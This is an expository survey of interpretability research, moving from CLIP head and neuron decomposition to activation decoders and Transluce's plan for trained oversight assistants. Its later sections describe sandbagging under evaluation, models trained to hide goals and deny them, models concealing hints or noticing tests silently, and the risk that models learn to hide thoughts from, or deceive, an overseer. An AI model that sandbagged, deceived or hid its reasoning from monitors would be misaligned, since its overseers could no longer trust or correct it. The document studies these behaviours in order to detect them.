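In ViT-L, the repair raised accuracy by 25 points on landbirds over water and by 12 on waterbirds over land. Accuracy fell by only one point on waterbirds over water, where the background had been helping. The repair worked less well in ViT-H, the largest model, which still recognized waterbirds 19 points less often over land than over water. That gap had been 33 points, but it narrowed partly because the model did worse over water. Perhaps the background reaches the output through heads that nobody marked, or is already mixed into what the other heads read.

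Removing random heads also gained ten points in ViT-L, though that figure is the best of five random draws. Some heads may harm performance on a given task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single CLIP head, chosen by trial and error, raised recall in an image-text retrieval task by up to 1.2%. The margin over the random control is therefore a fairer measure of what the labels contributed. It was 15 points in ViT-L and five or six in the other two models. The procedure also needed a person who already knew that the background was the problem.

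The other application adds up the terms by patch instead of by head. The dot product of each patch's total with "An image of a dog" gives a map of how much each part of the picture contributes to the match, and a threshold turns the map into an outline of the dog. Although CLIP was not trained to locate objects, this method reached a mean intersection over union (the overlap of the two outlines divided by their combined area) of 54.5% on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier heatmap method of explaining CLIP's outputs.

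### How far to trust the labels

TextSpan can only choose from the texts it is given. After seeing early results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The additions made it easier for TextSpan to identify a colour head, but it can only return poor matches for a head that tracks something the texts don't describe. They acknowledged that many heads had no clear role and offered two further explanations. Such heads may have no coherent role, or may have one only in combination with other heads.

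In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured how many attention heads have a clear role. They ran TextSpan on six CLIP models, took five texts for each head in the last four layers, and had ChatGPT propose a label. Three other language models then judged whether each text fitted the label. All three accepted all five texts for only 16.7% to 32.8% of heads, depending on the model, so most heads had no label that covered their whole list. Another 20% to 31% of heads missed this strict standard by one text.

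The consistent labels do give some information about what the heads do. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the location heads in a ViT-B model, its accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Across three ordinary classification tasks, removing the consistent heads did more damage than removing the least consistent ones in 15 of 18 comparisons.

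Researchers have since found CLIP's letter-reading heads without using a pool of texts. CLIP reads words in pictures, so it may label a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written across it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) broke the output of each late head into simpler features and marked the heads whose features depended mainly on patches with writing. They then stopped these heads from passing on anything from the image patches. Averaged over five sizes of CLIP, accuracy rose by 16 to 30 points on four sets of pictures with misleading words and fell by 0.4 points on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues criticize the earlier text-based analysis for ignoring where in the image a head gets its information. That is true of TextSpan, but the 2023 paper also mapped the patches behind individual heads' texts. Both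 studies support the main point that some late heads specialize in reading.

### From heads to neurons

This earlier work left out the MLPs, whose neurons affect the output mostly through later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied these neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. A neuron's direct effect is almost constant, so it explains little. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in output can also miss its effect, because other components can compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

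They therefore computed one particular route, from the neuron through all later attention heads and from there straight to the output. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds $p_i(I)\,w_n$ to the stream at position $i$, where $p_i(I)$ is its activation for image $I$ and $w_n$ a fixed vector. Each later head picks up a share of this and passes it on, so the neuron's second-order effect is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big[p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big]\;\big[P\,W^{l',h} w_n\big]$$

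Only the first of the two brackets depends on the image. Most automatic descriptions of neurons in language models are based on the inputs that activate a neuron, whereas this one is based on the neuron's effect on the output.

In layer 9 of ViT-B-32, a small CLIP model with 12 layers, replacing all the second-order effects with averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the activations themselves, which gives later components a chance to compensate, left it at 52.3%. The second-order effects were also simpler in two ways. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and it lay roughly along one direction $r_n$:

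$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

Here $x_n(I)$ is a number that varies with the image and $b_n$ is the average effect. The main direction explained 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% when the researchers measured the neuron's total influence. Using the approximation for every neuron in a layer hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, so the unexplained variance seems to matter little for that task.

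Because $r_n$ lies in the shared space, the researchers could write it as a weighted sum of a few texts:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector of text $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is its weight. A standard algorithm chooses the texts from a pool of up to 30,000 common words, or about 28,000 image descriptions, and sets all the other weights to zero. The weights can be negative. One neuron's strongest words included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect did show both boats and cars. Many neurons mixed unrelated concepts in this way. The researchers used such overlaps to generate pictures that CLIP misclassifies, and took this as evidence that the descriptions reflect how the model works.

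Still, it took 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, and a weighted list that long is too long for a reader to take in as an explanation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suggests another way to separate mixed meanings, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In CLIP, some of the features it found responded to land or water backgrounds in Waterbirds, while the model's original features mixed several concepts.

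Averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons closest to a class name also segmented images slightly better than the earlier method, scoring 59.0% compared with 58.1% in the same test. In ViT-L, the second-order effects were weaker and spread over more layers. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses neurons that work by changing where later heads attend. It also leaves out any effect of one neuron on another.

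### Beyond CLIP's vision transformers

Most image models have no text encoder, so their parts can't be compared directly with text. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) mapped the parts of five such models into CLIP's space. They automatically split each model's output into contributions from its components, then trained a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions would add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty kept each map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative size of what a component encodes.

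The translation is rough. Balasubramanian and colleagues could check it in DeiT, one of the models, because DeiT has its own vectors for the ImageNet classes. TextSpan's ten top classes for a component were the same before and after translation only 18.5% of the time, though a single shared map did worse, at 8%. They also found that components and properties did not match one to one. Several components often shared one property, and in the larger models individual components did not respond strongly to any. So they scored every component on every property instead of giving each component one label. Removing the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on a cleaned-up version of the Waterbirds dataset in all five models and in CLIP. In DeiT, it rose from 73.3% to 81.5%. They did not report a control in which they removed randomly chosen components.

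CLIP also comes in an older design, a ResNet, which has attention heads only at the end. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, argued that whole heads are too coarse a unit for this design because a few heads must represent many concepts. Single neurons were still too complex to reduce to one direction each, since doing so lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they split each neuron's effect by the head it passes through, one direction per neuron-head pair preserved the 70.7% accuracy. Many of the pairs still mixed several meanings.

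In language models, the unembedding can replace a text encoder, since it holds one direction for every token. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a greedy method much like TextSpan to rank the heads of Mistral-7B by how well country names explain their outputs. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads, 0.8% of the total, hurt performance more when the answer was a country name than when it was not, while reversing random heads had no significant effect. When they ranked heads using a list of offensive words instead, reversing 32 heads reduced toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another.

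## From Berkeley papers to Transluce's plan for oversight models, 2023 to 2026

TextSpan labels what an attention head does in general, using texts collected beforehand. To monitor a language model, people also need to know what information it has taken from a particular input. Researchers at Berkeley first decoded simple facts of this kind with probes they designed by hand. Later they trained a language model to answer questions about activations, and Transluce has built much of its research on that idea.

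### From hand-made probes to a model that answers questions

In the input "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome.", an ordinary probe can detect that the activations contain two names and two cities, but this doesn't show who lives where. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large language models mark the pairs with what they called binding IDs. The model attaches one vector to the activations at "Alice" and a matching one at "Paris", and a different pair at "Bob" and "Rome". Feng and Steinhardt confirmed this by swapping the vectors at the two names, which made the models answer as if Alice lived in Rome.

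Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used this finding in 2024 to build propositional probes. The method uses simple probes to pick out names and attributes, then pairs them by how well their binding IDs match. This produces a list of statements, such as "Alice lives in Paris." When a prompt injection, a backdoor or gender bias made the model answer wrongly, the decoded statements still reflected the input. But the method covers only the kinds of facts the researchers built into it.

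Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, removed that restriction by using a language model as the probe. It takes activations as input and answers open-ended questions about them in words. The main obstacle was that no dataset paired activations with descriptions, so they made one:

1. Put an instruction, such as to answer like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message, and have a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction.
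2. Run the subject model on both and record its activations at the ordinary message.
3. Insert these activations into a copy of the subject model, called the decoder, and train it to give the right answers.

The decoder has to infer the instruction from how that instruction affected the subject model's processing of later text. The trained decoder could uncover hidden system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to control the subject model, by adjusting the model until its activations led the decoder to a chosen answer.

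However, the training answers describe the instruction, not how the model interpreted it, so the label would be wrong if the model ignored the pirate instruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists as an open problem whether such a decoder generalizes beyond the activations it was trained on.

### Describing neurons by the million

Transluce launched in October 2024, according to the list of reports on its *Research* page. In 2025, personal donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI made up 32% and 6% of its revenue, respectively, and none of its revenue came directly from AI developers, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

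One of its first reports, led by Dami Choi, automated the labelling of neurons in language models. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, has 2.3 million neurons, far too many to describe by hand. Choi's team gave a language model passages on which a neuron was most active and had it propose descriptions. To score a description, a second model, the simulator, reads only the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, who later reused the method, give the score as the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations:

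$$\text{score}(d) = \text{corr}\big(\hat{a}(d),\, a\big)$$

Here $d$ is the description, $\hat{a}(d)$ the simulator's predictions and $a$ the neuron's real activations. A description that fits any neuron, such as "common words", scores badly because it gives the simulator little information for predicting the activations. Choi's team then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the highest-scoring descriptions. The trained model wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model.

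A reader later asked Steinhardt whether such training might produce descriptions that score well without being any better for people. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on real activations, not on a model's rating of the description. He conceded that the explainer was probably still exploiting the simulator to some extent by phrasing descriptions in ways that suit it. He added that the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better in manual spot checks.

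The descriptions helped explain a well-known mistake in which Llama-3.1-8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Transluce traced the error to neurons related to dates (September 11 comes after September 9) and corrected it by suppressing them.

### Answers that rest on a short list of concepts

LatentQA passes activations to its decoder whole, so a user can't see which part of them an answer depends on. Huang and colleagues put a bottleneck in between. In a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder has to answer from that list alone. At each token position, the encoder computes

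$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big)$$

The vector $a$ holds the subject model's activations at layer 15. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ compares it with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the 16 strongest concepts and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them back into a vector for the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions.

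Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of three stretches, each 16 tokens long. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two. The encoder compresses the activations from the middle stretch, and the decoder has to predict the last one. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1},\, E(a)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is a token of the last stretch and $E(a)$ the encoder's output for the middle one. During a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use. An extra term in the loss, which nudges unused concepts towards the current activations, kept more than 90% of them active.

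Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The labels were more reliable than LatentQA's because the data included only dialogues where the subject model's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption. The new decoder matched a LatentQA decoder on gender and age, two attributes left out of training, once it had been pretrained on at least 36 million tokens.

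The concepts became easier to describe with more data, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did worse than the new method on small amounts of data, but better on larger amounts when they could use 50 features per token. The plateau is a problem because the approach's main attraction is that it should keep improving with scale. Huang and colleagues found that other methods trained on predictions rather than on reconstructing activations also levelled off.

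One experiment tested whether the decoder could reveal something that the subject model concealed. Huang and colleagues asked for the 9,950th to the 9,999th prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked about shortcuts, the subject model tended to invent a clever method. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint far more often. Decoders without the bottleneck did this best, but they do not produce the list of concepts that people could inspect. The hint was also in the text that the subject model had just read, so a decoder could have recovered the hint without detecting whether the model used it.

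The concept lists allow a partial check on surprising answers. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers gave legal liability as the reason. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. The description also mentioned full stops, so the concept may be active on a lot of text unrelated to liability. Even a clearly legal concept would not show that liability caused the refusals.

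The evidence is better for the mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.9. Times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. In the earlier experiment, suppressing date neurons had already removed the error.

### Why overseers might improve faster than the models they oversee

In a January 2026 essay, Steinhardt generalized from these methods to argue that oversight must improve separately from general AI. People who check AI systems with ordinary chatbots, he wrote, will get superhuman help only once general AI is itself superhuman, which is too late. He argued that oversight can improve separately because most questions about a model have answers that are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. For instance, it is difficult to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program,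 but easy to confirm it once someone has found it. Training by trial and error works well on such problems and has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

Steinhardt sorted the questions into what happened, what could have happened and why it happened. Each kind can apply to a model's outputs, activations or training data. Claims about causes are the hardest to check, but researchers can test them by varying the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect follows. If specialized training works for all of these, small organizations could do leading safety work without building the most powerful models or having the conflict of interest that comes with selling them.

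His evidence for the separation was the neuron explainer, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4. But explaining neurons is a single narrow task with an automatic score and practically unlimited data, and GPT-4 had no special training for it. The result shows that a specialist can beat a larger generalist when answers are easy to check, but it doesn't show how many oversight questions meet that condition.

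### Experiments as training data

In Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), Steinhardt described how to train such an assistant. The plan is to express every question about a subject model as an experiment written in Python. A program can change the subject model's input, activations or training and measure what happens. The oversight assistant learns from records of a vast number of these experiments.

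The main example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse when it is being evaluated. The program starts from a description of a type of task, such as coding tasks of moderate difficulty. Another language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description, and the subject model does each one twice, once with a tag marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. A judge, also a language model, rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average rating is 7.5 without the tag and 5.5 with it, the gap is 2. The program records whether the gap is above 1.5, then records the description.

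The order of the two records matters. A person who worries about sandbagging doesn't have a description to test, and wants to know which kinds of task would produce a large gap. In statistical terms, they want the probability of a description $s$ given that the gap $g$ exceeds the threshold, which by Bayes' rule is

$$p(s \mid g > 1.5) \;\propto\; p(s)\; p(g > 1.5 \mid s)$$

The first factor favours natural descriptions, and the second favours descriptions that lead to sandbagging. Each record gives the gap before the description, so a language model trained to continue many such records also learns to predict descriptions that go with a large gap. The same training works for any other program, whichever outputs come first. Steinhardt hypothesises that every well-defined oversight question can take this form.

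He stresses that the training data can't be wrong, because the records come from running the programs. That is true of the outputs, but a program can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a tag announcing a safety evaluation might make replies more cautious or wordier, and a judge might rate them as less skilled even though the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Under the plan, people would check for this by examining the program and its results before accepting an answer.

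To get enough experiments, Transluce wants an AI model to read about 10,000 machine learning papers and write around ten programs inspired by each. A program that doesn't accurately reflect its paper is still usable, since its results are real. Using some 10,000 different inputs for each of the 100,000 programs would produce a billion records, or about a trillion tokens. Steinhardt considers the inputs riskier than the programs because the inputs determine $p(s)$ in the formula, so unnatural ones would teach the assistant to give unnatural answers.

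Some behaviours are so rare that a plausible guess will almost never produce them. For these, the plan adds reinforcement learning, in which the assistant proposes a distribution $q$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$, sees how it scored, and tries again. The reward is the average over $q$ of

$$\log p_0(x) + \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x, y) + \lambda J(x, y)$$

The first term rewards natural prompts, the second rewards responses that the subject model would really give, and the third rewards variety. In the last term, $J$ is the judge's verdict on whether the behaviour occurred, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Simply telling the model to misbehave would get little reward, because the judge can discount mere compliance and the model would rarely give a forced response. In a final round of training, the assistant learns to turn a plain-English question into a program, an explanation, and results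 that the user can check.

Steinhardt compares the planned growth to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and set tests for each stage in advance:

| Stage | Training records | Size of assistant | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single tasks | about 10,000 | 1–8 billion parameters | Easy tasks improve steadily, and harder ones begin to |
| 2. About 100 tasks together | about 100,000 | 8–30 billion | Training on many tasks helps with each one |
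| 3a. No task-specific training | about 1 million | about 30 billion | The assistant beats several simpler methods |
| 3b. The same at larger scale | about 10 million | about 100 billion | It beats the specialists from stage 1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on finding behaviours | not set | not set | It comes close to evolutionary search with equal computing power |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on many tasks | not set | not set | Broad training beats training on one type of task |

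The tests could show early whether the idea fails, since even stage 3b would use only 1% of the planned billion records. Stage 2 is the most informative, because the case for one general assistant depends on it learning something about one kind of experiment from another.

### Reports since the plan

Transluce has since published several studies of particular tasks from the plan. "Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation" and "Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models" appeared in August 2026, and "Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction" in November. These studies belong mainly to stage 1, because the plan treats finding a prompt that produces a given output, reading activations and predicting the effects of training as separate tasks. Judging by their titles, none of the studies Transluce had listed by November 6 tests stage 2, in which one assistant learns roughly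 a hundred tasks together.

Activation oracles are successors to the LatentQA decoder, trained on a broader mix of questions. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that they generalize far beyond their training and improve with more varied data. In one test, an oracle identified the secret word of a model trained to hint at the word without ever stating it.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (Choi et al., 2026) describes a recipe for training an oracle on activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Of the training examples, 37.5% concern the user. In another 37.5%, the oracle predicts text from the surrounding context, in 20% it gives the model's response, and in 5% it gives the model's next step of reasoning. The oracle trains on 288,000 examples, in 4,500 batches of 64. That is more examples than stage 2 requires, but they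 contain only 22.6 million tokens, less than a forty-thousandth of the trillion tokens in the plan.

Outside researchers already use these tools. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, Transluce supplied an early version of its oracle for the same model. The researchers had trained models to pursue hidden goals and deny them. They gave the oracle the activations from such a denial, asked whether the model had been truthful, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers. This gave them a second measure, independent of their own probe.

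But an oracle's answers can be hard to trust. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently made things up when pressed for detail. Many apparent successes could be explained by the oracle reconstructing the text near an activation and paraphrasing it, without reading anything else from the activation, because most of its training consists of predicting that text. The test didn't cover Transluce's oracles, but more than a third of the training in Choi's recipe also consists of predicting nearby text, as does the pretraining of Predictive Concept Decoders.

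### Can an overseer stay ahead?

A reader of the January essay liked the agenda but doubted that it covered the most dangerous cases. Some failures are hard to check even after someone has found them, such as a cheat that fools expert programmers, or a model that holds back on safety research. Steinhardt answered that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that can be checked, and that an assistant could learn how they combine. In the July plan, a program can likewise call the assistant to answer a smaller question. It is an open question whether this works for deception, because an assistant can be right about each component and still miss how the components fit together.

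The reader also asked what happens when developers train a model against its overseer. Penalizing every bad thought the overseer detects could teach the model to hide them. Using the overseer only for audits would avoid this but make it much less useful. Steinhardt mostly agreed. He doubted that rewarding and penalizing outputs is the right way to align models in the long run, and hoped that a better understanding of how training data shape behaviour would let developers fix problems at the source. Transluce's work on predicting the effects of training fits that hope, but developers may still be tempted to train against a detector that works.

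A related worry was that the plan assumes the subject model is honest. Steinhardt expected a sufficiently strong overseer to catch a deceptive subject. He thought the overseer itself was less likely to develop strange properties because it can be much smaller than the models it checks. The reader was not convinced, and pointed out that a more capable subject might learn to deceive even an overseer that is superhuman at grading outputs. Reading activations should make this harder, since the subject would have to disguise its internal processing as well as its words. However, the published tests mostly involve models that have no reason to disguise their processing.

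Anthropic has built a similar tool in a different way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, so the method needs no questions or labels. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but they became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so, and supported these findings with independent methods.

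Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The researchers released their training code and trained versions for popular open models. They share Steinhardt's aim of training language models to put activations into words, but they check a description by reconstructing the activation from it, whereas he plans to test answers by running experiments on the subject model. A close reconstruction shows only that the description carries enough information to recover the activation.
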